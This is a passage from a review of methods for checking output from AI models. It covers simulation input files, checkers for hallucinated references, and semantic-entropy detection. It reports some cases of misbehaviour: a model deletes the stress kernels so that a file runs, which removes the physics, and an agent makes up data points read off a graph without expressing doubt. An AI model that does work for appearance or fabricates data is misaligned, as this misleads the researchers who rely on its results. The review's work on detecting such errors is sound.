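| GPT-5.4 | Equation errors | 86.8% | 56.8% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Error log | 74.1% | 35.0% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Equation errors | 87.7% | 60.0% | 27.7% |

When the models were given only error logs, about half of the files that ran solved the wrong physics by this measure. Feedback on the equation helped all three models, but more than a quarter of all cases still ran but solved the wrong physics. A file counted as running if MOOSE started solving before the first error or showed no error within two seconds, so some of these simulations may have failed later.

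The comparison gives the equation feedback an advantage, because the models that received it also wrote out the contract before writing the file. In a separate test without the repair software, writing the contract alone raised Claude's average score from 0.744 to 0.800, and correcting the errors then raised it only to 0.816. DeepSeek gained more from the corrections. Its score rose from 0.599 to 0.668 with the contract and then to 0.782 with the corrections.

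Trying to make a file run can make its physics worse. If a kernel refers to a material property that the file does not define, deleting the kernel removes the error message but also a term from the equation. In one case about elasticity, a model deleted all the kernels for stress, and the score fell from 0.61 to zero. In another, the researchers asked for a file that would run, even if the model had to simplify the problem. They wanted to simulate heat and carbon moving through a two-dimensional steel part, but the model simulated only the temperature along a line.

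### What the comparison detects

Four models wrote 880 files directly from the requests. Of these, 766 were readable but differed from the reference, often only slightly. The comparison detects structural errors, such as a missing term or the wrong boundary condition, and 87.5% of the 766 files had at least one. The other 12.5% had errors only in coefficients or material properties. These files scored 0.94 on average, so most would probably pass the 0.85 threshold.

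The comparison itself helped to identify the errors, so these figures are not an independent detection rate. A better test used 30 pairs of simulations in which one version contained a deliberate error. All the simulations ran to completion, so checking whether they ran would not have caught any of the errors. Errors in the equation's structure lowered the IFS, but some errors in the size of a coefficient noticeably changed the result and still left the IFS near 1.

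Song and colleagues therefore added a second score for coefficients and material properties, which can be calculated only if both files state the values in a comparable form. Of 176 files where they could calculate it, 32 had a high IFS but a low second score. When they gave a model the list of mismatches for 22 such files, it corrected nearly all of them.

Neither score measures the simulation's accuracy, since a correct equation can still give poor results on a coarse grid. In ordinary use there is also no expert reference file, so the program compares the input file with a contract that a language model extracted from the request. If the model misread the request, the file can match the contract and both can be wrong.

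The approach also depends on software whose parts correspond neatly to terms in an equation. Song and colleagues tried it with one model on four other simulation tools. For one tool, the average score rose from 0.580 to 0.749 on 30 difficult cases but stayed at 0.779 on a more varied set of 25. They used seven to 11 cases for each of the other three tools.

### An omission copied from a paper

A request can itself be based on a faulty source, as happened when researchers at Idaho National Laboratory used AI agents to add two test cases to TMAP8 (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*). TMAP8 is a MOOSE-based code that simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through materials in fusion reactors.

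In the first case, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to reproduce a published model of tritium escaping from a lithium ceramic damaged by neutrons. The damage creates defects that trap tritium, and heating repairs them. The equation for the concentration of trapped tritium, C, should therefore contain a term −kC, where k is the rate at which defects disappear and release their tritium. The agent left this term out, so the simulation overestimated the trapped tritium, and repairing the defects barely changed its results.

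Bhave and colleagues trace the mistake to the published paper, whose fault they call an "ambiguity" in one place and an "omission" in another. People found the error through critical review and extensive testing; automated checks alone had not found it. A comparison like the one for MOOSE might not have helped if the contract came from the same paper, because the contract could have lacked the term too.

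Comparing a simulation with measurements can expose such a mistake, but a good fit does not prove that the equation is complete, because adjustable parameters can sometimes compensate for a missing term. After the agent helped adjust the model's parameters to the experimental data, the typical error fell from 23.1% to 9.2%.

The second case used a different agent, running on ChatGPT 5.4. It concerned the release of deuterium, another form of hydrogen, from tungsten with a thin oxide layer. The researchers asked the agent to read measurements off a published graph. The agent captured some of the complex trends but ignored some data points and made up others, without expressing any doubt. The researchers eventually read the graph by hand.

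The agents still seem to have saved time. A developer with little knowledge of the physics finished a test case in about six hours, while an experienced developer had taken four or five days on an earlier, similar case. Bhave and colleagues stress that this was not a controlled comparison. They require an independent person to review all such work, because a reviewer can question the source that the agent copied.

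### Giving the model the code or its documentation

Documentation improved the first drafts of MOOSE files but made almost no difference once the model received feedback. Song and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Flash up to eight excerpts from the official MOOSE documentation, which raised the average score of files written directly from the request from 0.599 to 0.672. When the model received feedback from error logs, 38.2% of files ran but were wrong with the documentation, and 39.1% without it. When it received feedback on the equation, the shares were 28.6% with the documentation and 27.7% without it. The excerpts came from a simple keyword search, so a better search might help more.

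Nobile and colleagues prepared more thoroughly for their questions about the IPPL library. A language model first wrote explanations of the library's functions, files and folders, and a program recorded which functions call which. For each question, the system then found the most relevant explanations and code and gave them to a small model to write the answer. The test had 100 questions, with one point for a right answer and half a point for a partly right one. The best model, Qwen3.5 with 9 billion weights, averaged 0.795 points.

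| Type of question | Answers from all seven models | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How to use a function or class | 84 | 0.88 |
| Where the code defines something | 105 | 0.78 |
| What a class is responsible for | 91 | 0.76 |
| What a file is for | 91 | 0.75 |
| What a method computes physically or numerically | 21 | 0.55 |
| How to build and install the library | 35 | 0.37 |

The models did best on questions about how to call the code and much worse on questions about what its methods compute, although there were only three of the latter. The study never had the models answer from memory, so it cannot show how much the retrieved code helped. GPT-5.4 wrote the questions and GPT-5.5 marked the answers, with no human check.

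Nobile and colleagues compared their system with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which searches the files itself. They ran Claude Code on the same small models as their system instead of the much larger ones it normally uses. The prepared explanations helped an older Qwen model with 7 billion weights, which scored 0.720 with them and 0.520 in Claude Code. For Gemma 4 with 12 billion weights, the scores were 0.675 and 0.665, a difference well within the margin of error. The explanations need rebuilding when the code changes, and a mistake in one could affect many answers.

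Information about dependencies between parts of a program seems more useful for changing code than for describing it. Atif and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b to convert three routines from a particle-physics simulation so they would run on more kinds of graphics processor. A conversion counted as a success only if the code compiled, ran and passed a validation test. All attempts used retrieval from the code, and in half of them the model also received extra context, including which functions call which. The table combines results from three randomness settings.

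| Routine | Retrieval only | With extra context |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear the stored data | 11 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Count the detector cells hit | 10 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Simulate the energy deposited | 0 of 30 | 4 of 30 |

The extra context made little difference when the same model wrote documentation. In the conversion test, it let the model convert the simplest routine almost reliably, but the model still failed in 26 of 30 attempts to convert the routine that computes most of the physics. That routine combines heavy calculation with data transfers between processors, and leaving out a single transfer makes the result wrong.

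## How automatic reference checkers work

A program can check a reference more easily than it can check a simulation, because public databases hold records of most published papers and a correct reference should match one of them. The simplest checkers only search for a paper with the right title. Better ones compare every field with the database record, since a corrupted reference often has a real title but the wrong authors.

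CiteTracer, a free program from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Ohio State University, compares every field of a reference. It classifies each reference as real, potential or hallucinated, and uses 12 codes to show why (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026, *Source or It Didn't Happen*). "Potential" means that the program cannot tell whether the reference is real and a person should check.

| Verdict | Code | Meaning |
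| --- | --- | --- |
| Real | R1 | Every field matches a record exactly |
| Real | R2 | Only the format differs, such as an initial for a first name |
| Real | R3 | "Et al." replaces part of the author list |
| Potential | P1 | An author's name is a nickname or another spelling, such as "Kate" for "Katherine" |
| Potential | P2 | The source is not academic, such as a blog post or a GitHub page |
| Potential | P3 | No database confirms or contradicts a minor detail, such as the page numbers |
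| Hallucinated | H1 | Wrong title |
| Hallucinated | H2 | Wrong authors |
| Hallucinated | H3 | Wrong journal or conference |
| Hallucinated | H4 | Wrong year |
| Hallucinated | H5 | Wrong identifier |
| Hallucinated | H6 | A record contradicts a minor detail |

A reference to a work that does not exist usually gets several codes, because inventing a paper requires inventing most of its details too. There is no separate code for nonexistent works.

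The label "hallucinated" can mislead because it also covers ordinary human mistakes. Under CiteTracer's rules, a missing author counts as H2 unless the reference has "et al." One reference in a computing education paper left out two of a brain-imaging study's six authors. That may just be careless copying. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), who report the case in *Testing Our Foundations*, did not count such omissions as hallucinations.

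### One corrupted reference, stage by stage

Denny and colleagues also found a reference that credited *Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be*, a 2023 conference paper, to David Weintrop, Shriram Krishnamurthi and Armando Fox. The title, conference and DOI were right, but Brett Becker and five others wrote the paper. Going by its published rules, CiteTracer should handle this reference as follows:

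1. It extracts the fields. One program finds the reference on the page and transcribes it. A language model then compares the transcription with an image of the reference and separates the authors, title, conference, year and DOI.
2. It searches a cache. This starts as a copy of DBLP, a computer science bibliography, and grows with every reference that CiteTracer judges to be real. The search probably finds the record of Becker's paper.
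3. It compares the fields by fixed rules, ignoring differences in capitals, punctuation and known abbreviations. If every field matched, the reference would be real and the search would end. Here, only the authors differ.
4. A second language model examines the difference. It considers whether the names could be initials, nicknames or other spellings of the same people, and finds that they are different people.
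5. The program sends the case to one of three judges, which are language models with separate instructions for each verdict. The "hallucinated" judge returns H2.
6. It keeps searching, because only a verdict of "real" ends the search early. It follows the DOI, queries eight scholarly databases and finally searches the web, comparing the fields again after each step. None of these should produce a record with the three wrong authors, so H2 stands.

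Checking a good reference therefore takes less computation than checking a bad one, which goes through every stage. In the main test, fixed rules alone settled 61.7% of the references, and another 3.6% needed only the cache or a shortcut for non-academic sources. The remaining 34.7% went to the judges. Overall, the system checked about one reference every two seconds.

Separate judges made a large difference in doubtful cases. When Li and colleagues replaced the three judges with a single general one, the F1 score for "potential" references fell from 95.8 to 20.8.

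### Catches and false alarms

Li and colleagues built the main test by taking real references from public databases and having a language model alter most of them. Of the 2,450 resulting references, 1,023 should count as real, 271 as potential and 1,156 as hallucinated. The checkers received them both as PDFs and in BibTeX, a format that already separates the fields. The table shows the share of hallucinated references that each checker labelled correctly, and the share of real ones that it wrongly labelled hallucinated.

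| Checker | Caught, BibTeX | Caught, PDF | False alarms, BibTeX | False alarms, PDF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CiteTracer | 99.8% | 99.8% | 3.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.7% | 90.0% | 5.9% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.9% | 79.9% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| Hallucinator | 24.5% | 26.5% | 3.0% | 17.1% |
| GPTZero | – | 67.5% | – | 37.2% |

CiteTracer missed only two of the bad references in either format, but on PDFs it raised more false alarms than either chatbot in the table. It also labelled another 2% of the real references "potential", so a person would have to check 5.7% of the real references in BibTeX and 9.1% of those in PDFs.

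The test probably overstates how well CiteTracer works. CiteTracer's designers wrote the codes, the test and the judges' instructions together. More importantly, every real reference came from a public database, so the false alarm rates are a poor guide to how often CiteTracer would wrongly flag real works that the databases lack. The test also left out non-academic sources (P2).

The second test used 957 fabricated references from papers that two conferences had rejected. CiteTracer labelled 929 hallucinated (97.1%), 28 potential and none real. The references averaged 2.24 types of error each, which should make them easier to catch than references with one altered field. The set contains no real references, so the test can't measure a false alarm rate. It also contains only fakes that the organisers had already spotted, and CiteTracer may do worse on fakes that nobody has noticed.

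Other checkers have done worse outside their own test sets. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes a system that was 97% accurate on artificial fakes but 90% on real cases. GPT-5.2's F1 score fell from 96% to 33% in the same comparison.

### Simpler checkers

*HalluCiteChecker* checks only the titles of references. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) designed it to run on an ordinary laptop without an internet connection or generative AI, because peer reviewers are often not allowed to upload a confidential manuscript or use a chatbot. A small trained model picks out the title of each reference. The program then compares it with the titles in copies of three databases: arXiv, DBLP and the ACL Anthology (a collection of papers on language processing). It flags the reference if no title is at least 90% similar.

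A checker that only matches titles would miss the false credit to Weintrop, because the title is real. An earlier paper by the same group, *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), argues that matching titles is enough to detect hallucinated references. That seems true only when the cited work does not exist. Of the 30 hallucinated references that Denny and colleagues confirmed, 17 combined a real title with at least some invented authors.

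The AtomGPT checker, which Neralla and colleagues tested, uses one language model to extract the fields and then looks for similar papers in Semantic Scholar. It scores the title, authors and venue from 0 to 100 each and combines them:

S = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × venue

The author score is the share of the cited authors whose surnames appear in the record. A total of 80 or more means "verified", 60–79 means "partial", and anything lower means "likely hallucinated". If the title and venue match perfectly, the reference to Weintrop scores

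0.60 × 100 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.15 × 100 = 75,

which is "partial". The weights have two awkward consequences. A reference with an exact real title scores at least 60, so it can never be "likely hallucinated", however wrong the rest is. And if the venue also matches, getting one author in five right is enough for "verified".

Neralla and colleagues ran the checker on GPTZero's 100 bad references from NeurIPS papers. It rated 66 "likely hallucinated", 28 "partial" and six "verified". The "partial" group had an average title score of 93.6 but an average author score of only 8.1, so the authors were a much better clue than the title. All six references wrongly rated "verified" had near-perfect title scores. For two of them, the program failed to extract the authors and used the title score in place of the missing author score, so a convincing title was enough to pass. The test included no real references,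 so it did not measure how often the checker raises false alarms.

The cheapest method needs no special software. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (Ali and Elawady, 2026) provides instructions that an examiner can paste into an ordinary chatbot to check the references in a student's dissertation. The chatbot first looks for each work in databases, then compares the reference's fields with the database record. For a few important references, the examiner or the chatbot also reads the source to see whether it supports the claim.

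Ali and Elawady tried the first two steps on 100 references, including ten they had made up and ten they had corrupted. Claude Sonnet 5 caught all ten invented works and "several" of the corrupted ones. Gemini Flash 3.5 caught nine invented works and missed one whose title resembled that of a real paper. Ali and Elawady do not report how many of the 80 good references the chatbots flagged, so it is hard to know how useful the method is.

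### Five checkers on the same references

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, counted both kinds of mistake. They checked 104 references from three documents by hand, found 71 good and 33 bad, and ran five free checkers on the same references.

| Checker | Bad references caught (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
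| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The two checkers that caught the most bad references also flagged about half of the good ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed almost half of the bad references. The sample is small, and 65 of the references came from one document. Some tools may also have been at a disadvantage, such as HalRef, which is designed for papers in one conference's layout.

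Hallucinator caught 88% of the bad references here and about a quarter in CiteTracer's test. Its result depends on the title and authors, while many of CiteTracer's altered references had a wrong year, venue or identifier instead. A checker's catch rate therefore means little unless you know what kinds of error were in the test.

### Ten false alarms for each bad reference

When bad references are rare, even an accurate checker raises mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that one reference in 1,000 is bad. A checker catches 95% of the bad references and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. In 100,000 references, the results would be:

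| | References | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | 100 | 95 |
| Good | 99,900 | 999 |

The checker raises 999/95 ≈ 10.5 false alarms for each correct flag, so fewer than one flag in 11 is right. For half the flags to be right, it would have to wrongly flag only about one in 1,050 good references.

One invented reference in 1,000 is a realistic rate, as it lies between the two audits' estimates for PubMed Central. At that rate, based on CiteTracer's own results, there would be about 33 false alarms for each true one on BibTeX files and about 68 on PDFs.

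Denny and colleagues had a similar experience. They used automatic checks and some manual screening to pick out 464 suspects from 113,588 references in computing education papers. After looking up each suspect by hand, they confirmed only 30.

The same hypothetical checker is much more useful on a list that a chatbot wrote from memory. If half of 1,000 references are bad, it would correctly flag 475 of them and wrongly flag five good ones. A flag is therefore more likely to be right when there is already reason to distrust the list.

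Several flags in one paper may be a reason to suspect something other than ordinary matching errors. *HalluCitation Matters* argues that such errors rarely affect several references in a row. This probably depends on the software, because a program that misreads one reference in an unusual layout is likely to misread others in the same list.

A stricter rule can also reduce false alarms, but it misses more fabricated references. In the *Lancet* audit, for example, most flags were correct, but references without a working identifier went unchecked.

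### Real works that look invented

Many false alarms come from badly extracted text. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, checked 5,514 references in 50 survey papers on AI and classified 939 of them (17.0%) as "phantoms" that led to no known work. But İlter attributes 737 of the phantoms to text garbled during extraction from PDFs, which would make most of them real papers. Only 48 resembled no known title at all. These categories are based on similarity scores, not on looking up each reference, so they are approximate. İlter still argues that 17% is probably too low, which is hard to reconcile with that breakdown. The paper has since been renamed *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

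The databases contain errors too. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors did not seem to match the records of the ACM, a large computing society. In 229 cases, the published PDF was correct and the ACM's copy of the reference was wrong. Special characters were a common cause, as when the surname "Chesñevar" became "Ches nevar".

Works in other languages are at particular risk, because a database may hold only a translated title. Suppose the invented paper *Rings Around Young Stars* had first appeared in German as *Ringe um junge Sterne*. Ignoring capitals, it takes 12 single-character edits to turn one title into the other, and the longer title has 24 characters. Their similarity is therefore

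1 − 12/24 = 0.5,

far below HalluCiteChecker's threshold of 0.9. Authors' names can also have several spellings in the Latin alphabet. CiteTracer's P1 code exists partly for this reason, and Ali and Elawady's instructions tell the chatbot to try translated titles.

Checkers may fail to find new papers because an index takes time to add them, and a checker that relies on a downloaded copy of the index is further behind. A paper's details may also change. If a preprint from 2025 appears in a journal in 2026, a reference to one version can seem to have the wrong year and venue when the database holds only the other.

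Grey literature, meaning reports, theses and other work published outside journals and books, may never appear in an index. İlter could not resolve another 32.3% of the references, and notes that many legitimate references in AI papers are to code, technical reports and blog posts. AtomGPT gives even a real work a score of zero if Semantic Scholar returns no similar paper. A dead link may also point to a page that once existed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* uses the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to distinguish these links from links to pages that never existed.

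A web search can find some of these works. Naser had a model with web search recheck 75 references that his program had classified as hallucinated, and the model classified eight as real. The model could be wrong too, since the web also contains mentions of papers that do not exist.

### Invented works that look real

When papers cite a work that Google Scholar cannot match to a document, it may create a stub record, marked "[CITATION]", from the details in their reference lists. This is useful for old printed books, but it can also give an invented paper a record and a citation count. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Aaron Tay (2025) describes a nonexistent paper with 43 citations on Google Scholar. Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, so the error may have begun with people rather than a chatbot, although Tay doubts that the dates are reliable.

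Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper. It searched the web, claimed that the paper existed and gave as evidence a page that only cited it. The paid version sometimes recognised the fake, but only by finding a social media post that had exposed it. CiteTracer does not query Google Scholar, but its last stage searches the web, so it might make the same mistake. The two audits of millions of papers used Google Scholar, so they may have accepted some invented works as real.

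OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar are safer in this respect because, according to Tay, they seem to show only references they can match to a work in their index. But if the matching is too loose, they can link an invented reference to a similar real paper.

A DOI does not guarantee that a paper is genuine either. 404 Media's *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* points out that anyone with a free account can create one on Zenodo, a public repository run by the physics laboratory CERN. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) searched Zenodo for two journals that do not exist and found 1,655 papers attributed to them, all with real DOIs. The most frequent author was "Elena Vasquez", with 77 papers. When Brzozowski and Chung asked Claude Sonnet 4 to invent an expert, it gave that name in about two-thirds of its answers. But real people have the name too, and most of the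 other frequent authors' names are not ones that any model is known to produce often, so the name alone does not prove that a model wrote a paper.

These papers would pass a simple check because they exist, although their journals do not and their authors probably do not either. If a reference's details were copied from Zenodo, CiteTracer would probably follow the DOI, find that every field matched and classify the reference as real. It would then add the reference to its cache, so the reference would pass the next check even sooner. AtomGPT would probably have rejected it, since Semantic Scholar listed none of the 1,655 papers in May 2026. But Semantic Scholar listed two other papers by "Elara Voss", a name that GPT models often use.

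Most of the Zenodo papers can be identified by their registration dates. They are dated 2020 to 2023, but DataCite, which registers Zenodo's DOIs, recorded 99% of them in March and April 2026. Researchers often upload old papers, so a late registration doesn't prove fraud. But the genuine uploads in Brzozowski and Chung's search also gave the publisher's DOI, and none of the 1,655 did.

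## Checking a technical answer link by link

Reference checkers compare a reference with a paper's record. A technical answer also contains claims about what a paper describes, how software works and who used it, and each of these links needs its own check. This constructed answer contains all three kinds of claim: "GADGET-2 (Teyssier 2002) is an adaptive-mesh code that was used for the Illustris simulation."

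All three names are real. GADGET-2 is a program that simulates how gas and dark matter form galaxies, and it is listed in the Astrophysics Source Code Library, a registry of research software. Romain Teyssier published a paper on a program of this kind in 2002, and Illustris is a set of large galaxy simulations from 2014. The answer would therefore pass a check that only confirmed the names exist, but everything it claims about GADGET-2 is false.

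### Finding the record that settles each link

The check has four steps:

1. Split the sentence into links, and write out both ends of each one.
2. Choose a record that could settle each link. For an author or a year, this is the journal's record. For how a code works, it is the manual or the paper that introduced the code. For what a study used, it is the study's methods section.
3. Look for the link in that record.
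4. Mark the link "supported", "contradicted" or "not found".

Three papers are enough to check the links about GADGET-2. Springel (2005), in *The cosmological simulation code GADGET-2*, introduces the code and explains that it represents both gas and dark matter as particles. Teyssier, in *Cosmological Hydrodynamics with Adaptive Mesh Refinement*, introduces a different code, RAMSES, which divides space into a grid of cells and splits them where it needs more detail. Astronomers call this an adaptive mesh. Vogelsberger, Genel and colleagues (2014), in *Introducing the Illustris Project*, report running Illustris with a third code, AREPO, whose mesh moves with the gas.

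| Link | Record that settles it | What the record contains | Mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teyssier published the cited paper in 2002 | Journal reference | *Astronomy and Astrophysics* 385, 337 (2002) | Supported |
| That paper describes GADGET-2 | Abstract of Teyssier's paper | It presents RAMSES | Contradicted |
| GADGET-2 is an adaptive-mesh code | Springel's paper | It represents gas as particles | Contradicted |
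| Illustris used GADGET-2 | Methods section of the Illustris paper | The team used AREPO | Contradicted |

The choice of record matters, as it does for D-FActScore. Springel's 2005 paper cannot describe a project from 2014, so anyone checking the last link against it would have to mark the link "not found". That would be no reason to think the link is false. Some links may stay "not found" in any record. For example, a claim about the inner workings of GADGET-3 is hard to check because its developers never released that version publicly, according to *Extracting Insights from Astrophysics Simulations* (2017).

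Records rarely contain an outright denial of a link. The Illustris team's description of their simulation method does not mention GADGET-2, but it contradicts the link by naming another code, AREPO, for the same job. This reasoning works only for relations that normally have one answer, such as which code computed the gas flow. If the claim had been that the Illustris team compared their results with a GADGET-2 simulation, finding AREPO in the methods section would not have shown whether it was true.

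A checker that takes a paper's year from a preprint can mark a correct reference as wrong. One preprint copy of Springel's GADGET-2 paper is dated 2 February 2008, but the journal's record gives 2005. The preprint of Teyssier's paper has question marks in place of the dates of receipt and acceptance, so the year in the table comes from the full reference in *Numerical Cosmology* (2025).

Some links take less reading to check. The Max Planck Institute for Astrophysics' *User guide for GADGET-2* names Volker Springel as the code's author in a single line, and the code's entry in the software registry describes its method in a sentence.

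### Why the false version sounds right

The invented sentence draws on real associations. In a survey of rival methods, Springel's paper on GADGET-2 cites Teyssier's 2002 paper as an example of work with adaptive meshes. GADGET-2, Teyssier and adaptive meshes therefore appear in one document, although Springel is contrasting the technique with his own. Both abstracts also contain the words "adaptive" and "tree". In GADGET-2, however, "adaptive" refers to the length of the time steps and the distance over which the code averages the gas. A program that only compared keywords could easily accept the false link.

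Illustris also has real connections to GADGET-2. Springel wrote AREPO and is one of the Illustris paper's authors. *Moving mesh cosmology* (2011) says that AREPO calculates gravity the same way GADGET does but uses a completely different method for the gas. GADGET-2 was used for another well-known project, the Millennium simulations, so it would have been correct to write "GADGET-2 (Springel 2005) is a particle-based code that was used for the Millennium simulation."

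Replacing one name cannot repair the original sentence, because each code fits a different part of it:

| Code | Described in Teyssier's 2002 paper | Adaptive mesh | Used for Illustris |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GADGET-2 | No | No, particles | No |
| RAMSES | Yes | Yes | No |
| AREPO | No | No, moving mesh | Yes |

Someone who noticed only the wrong author might change "GADGET-2" to "RAMSES". That would correct two links and leave the third false, so a corrected sentence needs checking again.

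### Ten answers to one question

Without a suitable record, a program can still look for signs that a model is guessing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, ask a model the same question several times and measure how much the meaning of its answers varies:

1. They sample several answers, usually ten, with enough randomness for the answers to differ.
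2. They group the answers by meaning. A language model judges whether two answers imply each other in the context of the question. "Springel" and "Volker Springel wrote it" would go in the same group.
3. They calculate the semantic entropy (SE) from the share of answers in each group, p:

SE = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over the groups. In the full method, p also depends on the probability the model gave to each answer. The simpler version counts answers instead. It works about as well and can be used with chatbots whose probabilities aren't available.

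Imagine that a model answers "Who wrote GADGET-2?" ten times, with these results:

| Group | Answers | p | −p ln p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Springel | 5 | 0.5 | 0.347 |
| Teyssier | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| Vogelsberger | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 1.030 |

The semantic entropy is about 1.03 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If all ten answers agreed, they would form one group with p = 1, and the entropy would be −1 × ln 1 = 0. If all ten differed, the entropy would reach its maximum, ln 10 ≈ 2.30. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, divides by this maximum to get a score from 0 to 1, which would be 0.45 here.

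The score applies to the question as a whole, so it would still be 1.03 if five answers had named Teyssier and three had named Springel. A high score is a reason to look the answer up, but it does not show which answer is right.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six models from 2023 and five sets of questions, including one on the life sciences. They measured how often it rated a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one. The average was 0.790, where 0.5 is chance. Entropy calculated without grouping the answers by meaning scored 0.691, and asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.698. The method was useful, but it rated the right answer as more doubtful in about a fifth of these comparisons.

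Some of those mistakes come from the grouping. In one example, the model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. It sometimes answered 1 October 1998 and sometimes only 1998. The program put these answers in separate groups because the full date implies the year, but not the reverse. The program then flagged the correct answer as a probable error.

For longer texts, the researchers used a version that checks one claim at a time. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the program calculated the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This mostly detected false claims better than asking the model directly whether each one was true.

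"Which code ran the Illustris simulation?" is a better question for checking the last link in the example than "Which simulation used GADGET-2?", because the second has several right answers. A model that knew them all could get a high score for naming a different one each time.

### Predicting the entropy from one answer

Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as writing one. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) introduced a method that requires less computation and uses the model's internal state. As *ShED-HD* (2025) explains, developers first calculate the semantic entropy of many questions in the usual way and label each as high or low. They then train a small program, called a probe, to predict the label from the model's internal state while the model produces a single answer. *SEReDeEP* (2025) builds on these probes to check answers based on retrieved documents.

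After training, a probe needs only one answer per question, but it needs access to the model's internal state, which users of most commercial chatbots do not have. Because a probe learns to predict entropy, even a perfect one would make the same mistakes as the entropy score.

Another option is to train a probe to predict whether answers are right. The one in Farquhar and colleagues' comparison averaged 0.687 and did worse when the test questions came from a different set than its training questions. In the experiments by Cheang and colleagues described earlier, detectors that read internal states did little better than chance on errors caused by strong associations. Known-entity features do not solve the problem either, because they respond to familiar names rather than to links.

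### Errors that stay the same

If a model answers "Teyssier" ten times out of ten, the semantic entropy is 0, as it would be for ten correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, and state that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh and Shokri (2026) conclude that detection techniques "detect consistency, not correctness". *Semantic Energy* (2025) also argues that semantic entropy fails in some situations and proposes a replacement.

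In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, Pranav A and colleagues (2026) divided the errors of four models into those with high and low agreement between repeated answers. High-agreement errors made up between 16% and 77% of each model's total. Checking only the links that vary between a model's answers could therefore miss few of its errors or most of them, depending on the model.

Detection scores were 0.35 to 0.46 lower for the high-agreement errors. Darshan and colleagues acknowledge that this gap is partly circular, because they sorted the errors by nearly the same quantity that the detector measures. They ran a stricter test on two diffusion models, which write a text by refining all of it over several steps instead of adding one word at a time. This test used signals from a single run instead of comparing answers. For one model, the high-agreement errors were still harder to detect in all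 three sets of questions. For the other, they were also harder to detect in all three, but only one of the differences was statistically significant.

Errors can also become stable within an answer. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) checked long answers from four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, against the web. It compared the first false or unsupported claim in a run with those immediately after it. Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower for the later claims, although there were nearly four times as many of them. In the largest model, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167. That model's claims were also 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported if the previous claim was. This is a preprint about small models, but it measures the snowballing described earlier.

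The GADGET-2 sentence shows how this could happen. Once a model has written "GADGET-2 (Teyssier 2002) is", the words "an adaptive-mesh code" are a natural continuation because they describe Teyssier's code. Given only the name GADGET-2, a model might well answer "particles". It therefore makes sense to ask about each link in a new conversation, without the original answer. Zabludoff and colleagues give similar advice, since continuing in the same chat seemed to reinforce earlier misunderstandings in their astronomy class.

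Rewording the question may also help expose a wrong answer. When Ganesh and Shokri varied their prompts, they found more than 50% inconsistency on some benchmarks, including the medical test Med-HALT. A wrong answer that stays the same through ten repetitions of one question may therefore change when someone rewords it. But an answer that stays the same after rewording could still be wrong.

### Asking another model

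A second model could catch an error that the first one makes every time. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) calculates semantic entropy over answers from several models, and reports that many of the combinations tested did substantially better than a single model. Darshan and colleagues found that one model often repeated the same error on a question where another model's errors varied, which may explain the improvement. In the astronomy class, one student had different chatbots check each other's work, and the class's report recommends the practice based on the students' impressions.

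Agreement between models is much weaker evidence than it seems, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

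To see what this does to a cross-check, take 100 questions that two models answer. Suppose that both are right on 60, only one is right on 20, and both are wrong on 20. If a is the share of their joint errors on which they give the same wrong answer, the chance that an answer they agree on is right is

60 / (60 + 20a)

If the models rarely share errors (a = 0.05), an answer they agree on has a 98% chance (60/61) of being right. If they often share errors (a = 0.6), the chance falls to 83% (60/72). Each model alone is right 70% of the time on average, so agreement still raises confidence in the second case, but by less than half as much as in the first.

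The problem persists in newer models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 305 multiple-choice questions without web search. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%.

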